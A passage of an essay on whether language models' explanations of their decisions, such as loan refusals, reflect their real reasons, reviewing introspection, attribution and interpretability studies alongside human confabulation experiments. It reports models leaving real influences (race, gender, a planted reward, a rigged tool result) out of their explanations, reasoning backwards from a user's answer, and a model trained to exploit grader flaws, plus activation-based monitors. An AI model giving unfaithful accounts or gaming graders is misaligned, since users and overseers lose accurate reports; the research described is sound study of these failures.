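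This suits the doctor, who can check each argument against her patient, much better than it suits a refused applicant, who wants to know what the bank did. The gardener whose letter wrongly cited low income could have followed its advice, but the effort would have been wasted. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and they present actionability as a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute. A bank therefore still needs some test of faithfulness before it can call its letters useful.

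### A good average with a factor missing

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations can improve predictions on average over many cases. Arcuschin and colleagues found that the explanation of a particular decision can still omit factors that affected it.

Suppose readers predict a bank model's decisions in 1,000 pairs of similar files. They get 800 right without explanations and 860 with them, which gives an NSG of 0.30. In 40 of the pairs, the applicants differ only in religion and the model reverses its decision because of it, but no explanation mentions religion. Readers who trust the explanations get all 40 wrong. They also make 100 other mistakes, so the score doesn't show that religion affected any decisions. Even if the explanations allowed perfect prediction in every other pair, readers would get 960 right. The NSG would then be 0.80, more than twice the best score of the 18 models,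 although the explanations in those 40 pairs would still omit religion.

An applicant can't tell from a good average whether the explanation she received is a bad one. The model's stated confidence helps slightly. When Claude Opus 4.5 rated its confidence as high, its explanations improved predictions by 17 points, compared with 9 points when it rated it as medium. But these are averages too, and a model can report high confidence even when its explanation misleads every reader.

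## Testing reports against decision weights set in advance

We can only check a model's explanation of a decision if we know its true reasons, and with a language model we usually don't. A bank that replaces its scorecard with a language model can only test explanations indirectly, by changing the facts of a case or by seeing whether the explanations help readers predict other decisions. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by choosing the reasons themselves. They trained models to make choices using randomly chosen weights, then asked the models what the weights were.

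### A hundred characters with random tastes

The models were GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both released by OpenAI in 2024. The first experiment had five steps.

1. The researchers made up 100 customers, many of them named after famous characters. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each kind of product had five attributes, and each customer got a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute.
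2. They trained both models on 50 choices by each customer. The examples showed two options and the customer's pick, but never the weights.
3. Each model made 50 new choices for each customer. A regression estimated from these choices how heavily the model was really weighing each attribute.
4. In separate conversations, the researchers showed the model more pairs of options. They asked it to report how heavily it was weighing each attribute, without revealing its choice. They asked ten times per customer and averaged the answers.
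5. They compared the reported weights with the estimated ones.

Suppose Macbeth is choosing between two condos. Each attribute runs from 0, the lowest value on the market, to 1, the highest. If condos range from 500 to 1,500 square feet, one of 1,400 square feet counts as 0.9. Multiplying this scaled value by the attribute's weight gives the points for that attribute.

| Attribute | Weight | Condo A | Points | Condo B | Points |
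|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −60 | 0.9 | −54 | 0.4 | −24 |
| Ceiling height | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Walkability | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Natural light | −30 | 0.8 | −24 | 0.7 | −21 |
| Quiet | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.2 | 8 |
| Total | | | −28 | | 29 |

Macbeth picks condo B. The regression works backwards from many such choices. It looks for the weights βᵢ that best fit

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ βᵢdᵢ))

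where P(A) is the chance of choosing A and dᵢ is A's value on attribute i minus B's.

This Macbeth dislikes big, bright condos, so a model that relied on common sense would get both weights wrong. The model also couldn't work them out from its earlier choices, because it reported them in a new conversation.

### How closely the reports matched

The training taught the models to use weights similar to the planted ones, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights they used were 0.54 and 0.50. When the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had never seen the customers' choices, the figures were 0.10 and −0.01. So the trained models' reports contained information about how they decided, even though the examples they learned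 from never stated the weights.

The match is still only partial. If the weights followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that the model got the direction of an attribute wrong about a third of the time, for example by reporting that it favored natural light when it avoided it. Most of these mistakes would involve attributes with small weights.

In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the customers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation the researchers know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

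### Preferences that nobody planted

The third experiment is closer to real use because it did not use random weights, which no bank would put into a loan model. The researchers asked the models to choose on behalf of 100 customers who had not appeared in training, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, so the models had to rely on their own ideas about what these customers would like. After training on correct reports, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

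The reports clearly became more accurate, but it is harder to tell why. The random weights had ruled out common sense as an explanation, but this experiment had no such safeguard. A model might assume that Valjean wants cheap cereal, choose on that basis, and report the same assumption when asked. Another model could have guessed the same thing. The training may also have taught the models to use the −100 to 100 scale more sensibly.

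All three experiments also specified which five attributes the models should report on, so a model influenced by something else, such as an applicant's religion, would have had no way to report it.

### A general policy and a single decision

The reported weights describe a general policy, not the reason for any one decision. Walkability has the largest weight in Macbeth's policy, and it accounted for 40 of the 57 points by which condo B won. If both condos had been equally walkable, he would still have picked B, but mainly because it was smaller. A report that he cares most about walkability would still be true, but it would not explain that choice.

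With accurate weights and the facts of the case, anyone could calculate what decided it, as with a scorecard. A correlation of 0.54 is too low for that. The calculation also assumes that each attribute counts separately, which isn't true of a bank that uses the AND rule.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to know how the reports arise. Training the models on the choices may, as a side effect, have taught them to give matching reports without examining what happens during a decision. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, credit the study with strong controls but stress the same reservation. This matters to anyone with an unusual case, because a model that has merely stored the fact that it gives weight to late payments may cite them even when something else determined the decision.

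### Models that choose well and report badly

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. Models of every size, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, learned to make choices that closely matched the planted weights, but only the largest began to report those weights correctly. For reasons nobody has explained, two smaller models' reports correlated negatively with their choices, meaning their reports tended to describe the opposite of what they did.

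Even the largest model learned to make the right choices long before it learned to report how it made them. Early in one training run, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the planted weights, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. Later in the run, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A bank that checked only whether its model made the right decisions would have been satisfied at both stages, even though the explanations it sent out at the earlier stage would have been mostly worthless.

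Atkinson and colleagues also tested whether accurate reports come from the same parts of the model as the choices. They trained 64 small add-ons, each for a single new customer. The 32 added to the early version of the model reported badly, and the 32 added to the later version reported well. They then measured how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means the two patterns of contributions are identical, the add-ons that reported well averaged 0.34 and those that reported badly averaged 0.08.

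This suggests that accurate reports are at least partly connected to the decisions they describe. But the two groups overlap, so the measure can't be used to certify any one model. Some models that reported accurately scored low, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these may be "correct confabulators", whose reports are right but not connected to how they made their decisions.

### What a model knows that an outsider doesn't

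A person can tell that she is hungry without watching herself eat. Philosophers call this privileged access. If a language model had something like it, that would be a good reason to ask the model for its reasons rather than an outside expert. A correct self-report isn't enough to show that a model has this access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts a case in which a model correctly identified its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. But when researchers asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was. Another model that read the same sentence could guess the temperature just as well.

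Singh and colleagues found a similar problem when models had to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' internal activity. A simple program that saw only the input text did as well or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the evidence for privileged access is mixed. In the study of 18 models, models' own explanations predicted their decisions only slightly better than borrowed ones did.

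The best evidence in favor comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They ran experiments on a model and then trained a copy of it, along with other models, to predict the results. In one experiment, they replaced part of the model's internal activity while it completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of". In another, they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question. The models had to state whether the answer would change, and to what. These are the shares of exactly correct predictions about Qwen3-8B:

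| Model making the prediction | Replaced activity | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training helped a lot, and it helped the model's own copy most. The hint experiment also concerns individual decisions, so it is more useful to an applicant than a list of general weights. But the copy may not need information about why the original answered as it did. It could answer the question itself without the hint and compare that answer with the original's, whereas Llama has to learn how Qwen tends to answer.

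Li and colleagues also trained models to describe what triggers particular patterns of activity inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B described its own patterns better than Qwen3-8B did, and on most measures better than a version of Llama nearly nine times its size. But its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, did about equally well, so the advantage seems to come from having internals similar to those being described. Li and colleagues warn that in high-stakes uses, people must still check such descriptions by more rigorous methods.

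Karvonen and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on unexpected behavior they found in models' replies to real prompts. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behavior or the other model's. Each model learned to predict the other's behavior as well as the other model did itself. So the advantage that Li and colleagues found with planted hints may not extend to ordinary decisions. If it doesn't, a bank could just as well train a separate model to explain its loan model's decisions.

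### When training changes the decisions

Training a model to explain itself can also change how it decides, so its explanations might describe how it decided before the training. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models to predict whether removing part of a prompt would change their response. In one task, background instructions included the user's role, such as teacher. The model had to predict whether removing those instructions would change whether it answered or refused the user's request.

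The correct answers in the training data all came from the original model. Even so, when training also penalized drifting from the original behavior, the trained model's explanations fitted its new behavior in 63 to 82 percent of the cases where the two models behaved differently, depending on the task. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better.

Guo and colleagues then swapped internal activity between pairs of prompts. Swaps that shifted the model's answer also shifted its explanation (a correlation of 0.89, versus 0.53 for a model trained without the penalty). This is good evidence that training can tie an explanation to the decision itself, at least when the question names the factor.

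### Matching explanations to attributions

Other researchers use attribution methods to decide which explanations to reward. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions and write five explanations of each answer. An attribution method then ranked the words of the question by their influence on the answer and by their influence on each explanation. The researchers considered an explanation more consistent the more closely its ranking matched the answer's, and trained the models to prefer the most consistent of the five to the least consistent.

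The gains were small. For one model and set of questions, with LIME as the attribution method, the average correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.18 to 0.21. Admoni and colleagues report a 57 percent improvement for the worst explanations, from 0.05 to 0.08. The gains generally did not carry over to other attribution methods. LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients picked the same best explanation out of five only about a fifth of the time, as expected by chance.

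The score also doesn't depend on what an explanation says. Suppose an applicant's religion sways a loan decision. The sentence about religion might also influence the wording of the explanation, and the explanation would then score well even if it never mentioned religion. So this training seems to have improved the result on one chosen test, with little sign that the models' explanations became more truthful.

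In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used attributions more directly, to write one-word explanations for models to learn from. The models' explanations improved on all three tasks, with some signs of improvement on tasks they hadn't trained on. But the one-word explanations are only as good as the attributions, which Bilodeau and colleagues showed can be unreliable.

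### Rewarding a model for mentioning what mattered

A more direct approach is to reward a model for mentioning a factor if and only if the factor changed its decision. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, did this with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model decides that he wants to be helpful. When the researchers insert the word "secretly", the model decides that he wants to take the credit. An explanation that mentions the secrecy then earns a reward of 1, and one that doesn't earns 0. If the word had not changed the decision, the rewards would be reversed.

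They measured success by the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. For random words like "secretly", training raised this correlation from near zero to 0.54 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. For inserted hints, such as a teacher's opinion about the answer, they report 0.66 and 0.61. However, they give the same two figures for a different training method, so one pair may be a mistake.

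That other method taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision, and they became fairly good at it. But when Cheah and colleagues asked the same models to explain their decisions, the models often still wrote that the word had no effect. A model can therefore learn to detect an influence and still leave it out of its explanations. In this experiment, only the reward for mentioning the influence made the explanations match what the models could detect.

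Some of the improvement may not be real. The researchers relied partly on the original model's decisions to judge whether a word mattered, so the trained model may have scored better by changing its decisions to fit. They didn't measure how much this happened. The explanations also got shorter, especially when the model mentioned no influence, which lowers the risk of citing something irrelevant but gives the reader less to check.

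The larger problem is that the training transferred poorly between random words and hints. Llama scored 0.18 on hints after training on random words, and the reverse direction and Qwen both showed less transfer. A bank could use this method to train its model to report when religion affects a loan decision. But to calculate the rewards, the bank would have to run thousands of files with and without the sentence about religion, so it would already know the answer for those files. The training would be most valuable for factors that nobody had thought to test, such as the formality of an applicant's letter, but the evidence that it would work is weakest for those factors.

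Karvonen and colleagues' training transferred better. Their models trained on edits to real prompts, and also got better at predicting the effect of planted hints, which they had never practiced on. These models only answered yes-or-no questions about edits that someone else had proposed. The researchers also trained models to explain their behavior in their own words. These explanations helped weaker models predict what an edit would do, but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

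## Looking inside the model while it decides

A bank that runs its own language model can record every number the model calculates while deciding on a loan. In principle, nobody has to rely on the model's own explanation of its decision. But the record contains a huge quantity of unlabeled numbers, and researchers can so far interpret only parts of it.

### Internal features and the links between them

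A language model splits text into words and pieces of words and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it calculates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece. These numbers come partly from artificial neurons. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so examining neurons one by one explains little.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, got around this by training a second network to stand in for the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The second network has 30 million units, only a few of which are active at any moment. To label a unit, they looked at the texts that activated it most. One unit, for example, responds most strongly to the word "preeclampsia". Researchers also call these units "features", but here the word means a pattern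 of activity in the network, not an item of information about a person in a credit file.

An attribution graph maps how a model's internal features contributed to one output. Each active feature is a point on the graph, and each arrow between points has a number for how strongly the first feature raised or lowered the second. The last point is the word the model wrote. A complete graph is too big to read, so the researchers removed the weakest points and arrows and grouped similar features by hand.

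The graph describes the stand-in, so each arrow is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test these hypotheses, the researchers suppressed groups of features in Claude far below their normal level and recorded what changed. For example, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

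Some of these results are less informative than they look, because the procedure holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer. Certain effects on other internal features will therefore match the graph whatever the original model does. A change in the model's answer is much better evidence, and Lindsey and colleagues give it the most weight.

### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Lindsey and colleagues found that it used two paths at once. In the approximate path, internal features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. In the other path, which used only the last digits, a 6 and a 9 activated a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

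When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Part of this is close to the truth, since the model did combine the 6 with the 9. But the graph shows the model making a rough estimate rather than carrying a 1.

The model is making the same mistake as the loan officer. Carrying the 1 is a correct way to get 95, but the model didn't use it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately, without being shown a method. The same could easily happen with loans. A model trained on thousands of explanations of why banks refuse people can write a good one whether or not that explanation matches how it made its own decision.

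The last-digit feature was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic, when the model was about to write the year of an article in volume 36 of *Polymer*, a journal founded around 1960. To get 1995, the model had in effect added 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model wrote 1998. This is good evidence that the label "6 plus 9" describes what the original feature does.

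### A diagnosis that the notes never mentioned

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model a short medical case. A 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. They asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and the model answered "visual disturbances". Its other likely answer was protein in the urine.

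Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The word didn't appear in the prompt, but the model's internal features for it were active. Most of their input came from the features for pregnancy, followed by those for blood pressure and then the other symptoms. The preeclampsia features activated features for further symptoms, including the two likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active.

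The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for preeclampsia symptoms switched off, and the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which is common in the other candidate diagnosis, gallbladder and bile duct disorders. So the model had used preeclampsia to choose its original question.

The model also gave a rationale, writing that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia and that visual disturbances were a warning sign. Lindsey and colleagues quote it in a note but did not test it against the graph. The rationale and the graph agree about the diagnosis, but the rationale refers only to "this presentation" without naming the findings that mattered, so the two can't be compared on that point. The experiment established what produced the question, but the rationale is standard textbook medicine, and the model might have written it even if something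 else had produced the question.

In another of their cases, which was less clear, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and the model chose to ask about chest pain. It explained at length that chest pain would point to a more urgent heart problem than the heart failure his symptoms suggested. Internal features for both conditions were active, but those for the urgent problem received only weak input from the man's symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had really weighed one diagnosis against the other, or whether the urgency had affected its choice, though the explanation would have given a doctor no reason to doubt either.

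Researchers compared a model's written reasoning with its internal activity on a math problem. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate on its own, and multiply the result by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model then wrote that the cosine was 0.8. A graph of its internal activity showed that it had got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5, and suppressing the features for 4 or 5 moved the answer away from 0.8. The written steps looked like a calculation that led to 4, but the model had started from 4 and worked backwards.

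### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the findings cover only a small fraction of what the model does. The medical cases were simple, with textbook symptoms. The researchers also found that the model often seems to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some medically sounder than others.

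One large omission is attention, the part of the model that moves information from one word to another. The method copies the original model's attention without explaining it, so the graph for the cosine problem can show what the model did with the user's answer but not why it used that answer. The method is also poor at explaining why an internal feature stayed inactive. If a model ignored an applicant's twenty years of prompt payments, the graph might not show why.

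Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words. An applicant's bank statements contain thousands of words. A bank that refuses hundreds of people a day could hardly have used this method to explain each refusal in its letters, though newer tools may have shortened the work.

### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

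Researchers who already suspect a particular factor can look for it without mapping the whole calculation. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) looked only for race and gender. They asked language models to decide which applicants to interview. The resumes came from real information technology workers, with the names changed to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Each prompt also included one of four warnings against bias, such as a reminder of the discrimination laws.

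In this simple setting the warnings worked, and the models treated the groups almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the warnings still in place, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. Mistral Small 24B's gap, for example, grew from 2 points to 11. The differences consistently favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description of itself, which the researchers suspected was the cause, had little effect.

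Asking three commercial models to reason before deciding eliminated the racial gap at first, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for mentions of race and gender and had GPT-4o read it as well, but found none. They also examined 63 resumes on which Claude 4 Sonnet, which has extra training in reasoning, changed its decision with the applicant's apparent race or gender. It never acknowledged either factor. Arcuschin and colleagues later found the same sort of omission in tests on loans and hiring.

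Karvonen and Marks next tried to remove race and gender from the calculation itself. They ran a model on many short invented scenarios and averaged its activations for each group. The difference between the averages for two groups gives a direction, which works like an axis with one group towards each end. While the model read a resume, they moved its activity to the midpoint of that axis:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

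In this formula, v is the list of activations at one layer, u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and v·u measures how far v lies along that direction. The midpoint between the two groups' averages is b. If the averages are 1 and 3, then b is 2, and a resume at 2.8 moves to 2. Everything at right angles to u stays the same. The researchers did this for race and for gender, at every layer and for every piece of text.

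The edit cut the differences to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually to below 1. It worked even when the only clue to race was whether a candidate belonged to an alumni group for Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or for Georgetown or Emory. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and their overall interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

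This is strong evidence that activity along those directions influenced the decisions. The edit also reduces the unfairness, whereas an explanation would only report it. However, Karvonen and Marks checked the written reasoning of commercial models and edited only open ones, whose internals anyone can download. So they didn't show, for any one model, both that its reasoning concealed the effect of race and that the edit removed that effect.

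The result is also an average, so a rejected applicant still wouldn't know whether he was denied an interview because of his race. An employer could run his resume repeatedly with and without the edit. If he was usually rejected without it and usually accepted with it, race or gender probably mattered in his case. Some doubt would remain, since the lower scores on general knowledge suggest that the edit disturbs other things too. And people would only run this test for factors they already suspected.

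### Testing the concepts that an explanation names

Milan Bhan and colleagues introduced a method called NeuroFaith in 2025. It identifies the main concepts in a model's explanation of its prediction, then tests inside the model whether those concepts influence the prediction. The researchers applied it to classification and to questions that take two steps to answer.

The question about Dallas is of the second kind. Suppose a model explains that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. If altering the activity that represents Texas changes the answer, as it did in Claude, the step about Texas is faithful. If the answer stays the same, the model may have memorized that Dallas goes with Austin and included the step about Texas because it sounds right.

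Altering the internal activity, unlike editing the text of a case, leaves the words unchanged, so the model can't react to an odd edit. But it can have side effects of its own, as the hiring study found.

Because this kind of test starts from the explanation, it can find false reasons more easily than missing ones. If a bank's model refuses an applicant because of her late payments and her religion, but its explanation mentions only the payments, the payments would pass the test. The result also depends on finding the right activity inside the model. If researchers alter a pattern that merely accompanies late payments, they may reject a true explanation or accept a false one.

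### Translating activity into text

A more recent method, the natural language autoencoder, turns a model's activations into ordinary sentences without requiring anyone to guess a factor in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two modified copies of the model they were studying. The first copy receives the activations at one point in a text and describes them in a few paragraphs. The second receives only this description and tries to reconstruct the activations. The two copies train together, and the first earns a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

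They measure success by

1 − (average reconstruction error) / (average error from always guessing the mean)

which is 0 if the descriptions are no help and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. Their tools reached 0.6 to 0.8. This is a different exercise from training a model to describe what triggers its own internal features, as Li and colleagues did, because nobody has to supply correct descriptions for the main training. The researchers used summaries written by another model only to get it started.

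The translations helped explain a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a calculation. The user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, so a user would have assumed that 491 came from the tool. The translations suggested that Claude had already worked out 491 while reading the question and had relied on that. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the earlier answer influenced Claude's response more than the tool's result did.

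In a harder test, AI auditors had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. The model had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and all of them exploited supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors who could read the translations found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without seeing the model's training data, compared with less than 3 percent using other tools.

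Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved further in this direction, putting less effort into a complete account of how models work and more into tools that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models are writing down less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs monitors on models in use that are based on tools for translating internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defense. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change of strategy a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

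A monitor can be useful even if it is often wrong, because a person can investigate what it flags. An applicant who receives a wrong explanation usually has no way to check it.

### How researchers check the translation

A good reconstruction shows that a description carries information about the activations, but the description could still be false. The two copies might even develop a private code in which ordinary words stand for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. If the copies had been using a code, these changes should have ruined the reconstruction, but they made it only slightly worse.

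Some of the descriptions contain made-up details. For example, while Claude worked on a rhyme about a rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred from one word to the next were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim usually made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

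Those claims were all about the text, which anyone can read. Claims about the model's reasons are harder to check, and the best evidence for them comes from changing the description and seeing whether the model's behavior changes to match. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but background instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without that line, it always gave an odd number.

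The translations did mention the reward. The researchers rewrote them so that even numbers earned a penalty, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activity at a single point. Claude then gave odd numbers far more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The translations had therefore revealed an influence on the decision that Claude's answer left out, which is what a refused applicant would want from such a tool. In the rabbit rhyme, a similar edit replacing the rabbit with a mouse worked only about half the time.

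Asking a direct question, such as whether the applicant's religion counted against her, would be more convenient. *LatentQA* describes a way to train a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained tools of this type, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 percent, and the tools confidently made up some answers. A question about religion also gives the tool a cue for what kind of answer to make up. An unprompted description that mentions her religion is better evidence, though a description may well leave religion out even when it mattered.

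Other tools read out single concepts instead of whole sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates*, as an early result, that the J++ lens, their latest version of one such tool, finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. A short list of concepts is less likely to include invented details than a paragraph is, but the reader has to work out how the concepts are connected.

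### What a refused applicant would learn

Suppose the bank's language model refuses our applicant, and the bank gets one of the clear graphs. It shows internal features for late payments activating features for an unreliable borrower, which lead the model to answer "refused". When the bank suppresses the late-payment features, the model approves her. The bank can then tell her that late payments caused the refusal, with better evidence than most lenders have for the reasons in their refusal letters.

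But the letter would still give "late payments" as the reason. She can't check the graph, and a list of internal features would help her no more than the complicated formula that the EU's Court of Justice found inadequate in CK's case. The graph is useful mainly to the bank, or to a regulator who wants to know whether the bank's letters are true. It also starts from the text of her file, so it can't show that the late payments were someone else's.

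The label "unreliable borrower" could also mislead the bank. A researcher chose it after reading texts that activate those features, but the features might also respond to renting or to certain neighborhoods. Whether the bank may rely on them depends on what activated them in her case, so somebody has to trace the arrows back to particular entries in her file. If her debt alone would also have led to a rejection, suppressing the features for late payments would not change the decision, and the bank might wrongly conclude that those features hadn't mattered.

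Many banks couldn't run these tests. A bank that rents a commercial model over the internet normally sees only the model's text output, while the developer keeps the internals private. Like the lender that turned down OQ because of a score from SCHUFA, the bank would make the decision, but another company would hold the evidence of how the model reached it.

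## Experiments with people who give and receive reasons

Psychologists have found that people's explanations of their own choices are often wrong too. If a loan officer had refused our applicant, he could have told her why in a few sentences, but his explanation might have been wrong.

### Causes that people missed

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked why they did something, people look for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, so they are right only when the real cause is noticeable and sounds like a reason.

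In one of their studies, 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, possibly because shoppers like to look at everything before they choose. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it.

In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". On average, memorizing the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying things like "My mother uses Tide" or that they liked the box.

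Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked around the room, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned the hint. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he knew from other trials was no help. All of them said the twirling had helped and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

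Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but most of the influences they had counted on had no effect. Later critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes people supposedly can't report, and that several studies by Nisbett and his associates used unsuitable statistics. A reanalysis of one of those studies found clear evidence that people did know what had influenced them.

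The detergent study also can't show that any particular student was wrong. If 10 percent would have said "Tide" anyway, then the words "ocean" and "moon" made no difference for about half of the 20 percent who said it. For those students, their mothers' laundry may have been the real reason.

### Defending a choice they hadn't made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when people give false reasons. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After three of the choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

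People noticed the switch at the time in only 13 percent of 354 trials. The figure was at most 26 percent when counting everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed something. People noticed it no more often when the two faces looked very different. One person who had chosen a blond woman said they liked her dark hair, which only the other woman had. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, such as her smile, even though the woman they were now shown wasn't smiling.

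Raters who didn't know which photographs the experimenter had switched found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations for switched and unswitched photographs, so a listener could not have used these signs to pick out the false ones. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 percent believed they would have spotted such a trick.

The same group later repeated the experiment with products that people tasted or smelled, and they noticed no more than a third of the switches. According to *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021), the effect extends to economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgments.

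The experiment proves that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, but not that they invent reasons for their real choices. Johansson and colleagues mention that possibility but call it a radical reading of their results. A person who picks a face in a few seconds may also have had no particular reason for the choice, unlike a loan officer who has spent half an hour on a file.

### When people know what mattered to them

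People can report their reasons quite accurately in some conditions. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes five studies with 1,144 people in total. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies to watch. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the quality of its kitchen. Participants then reported how heavily they had weighed each attribute, and the researchers estimated the true weights from the choices. Plunkett and colleagues used much the same procedure on language models with planted attribute weights.

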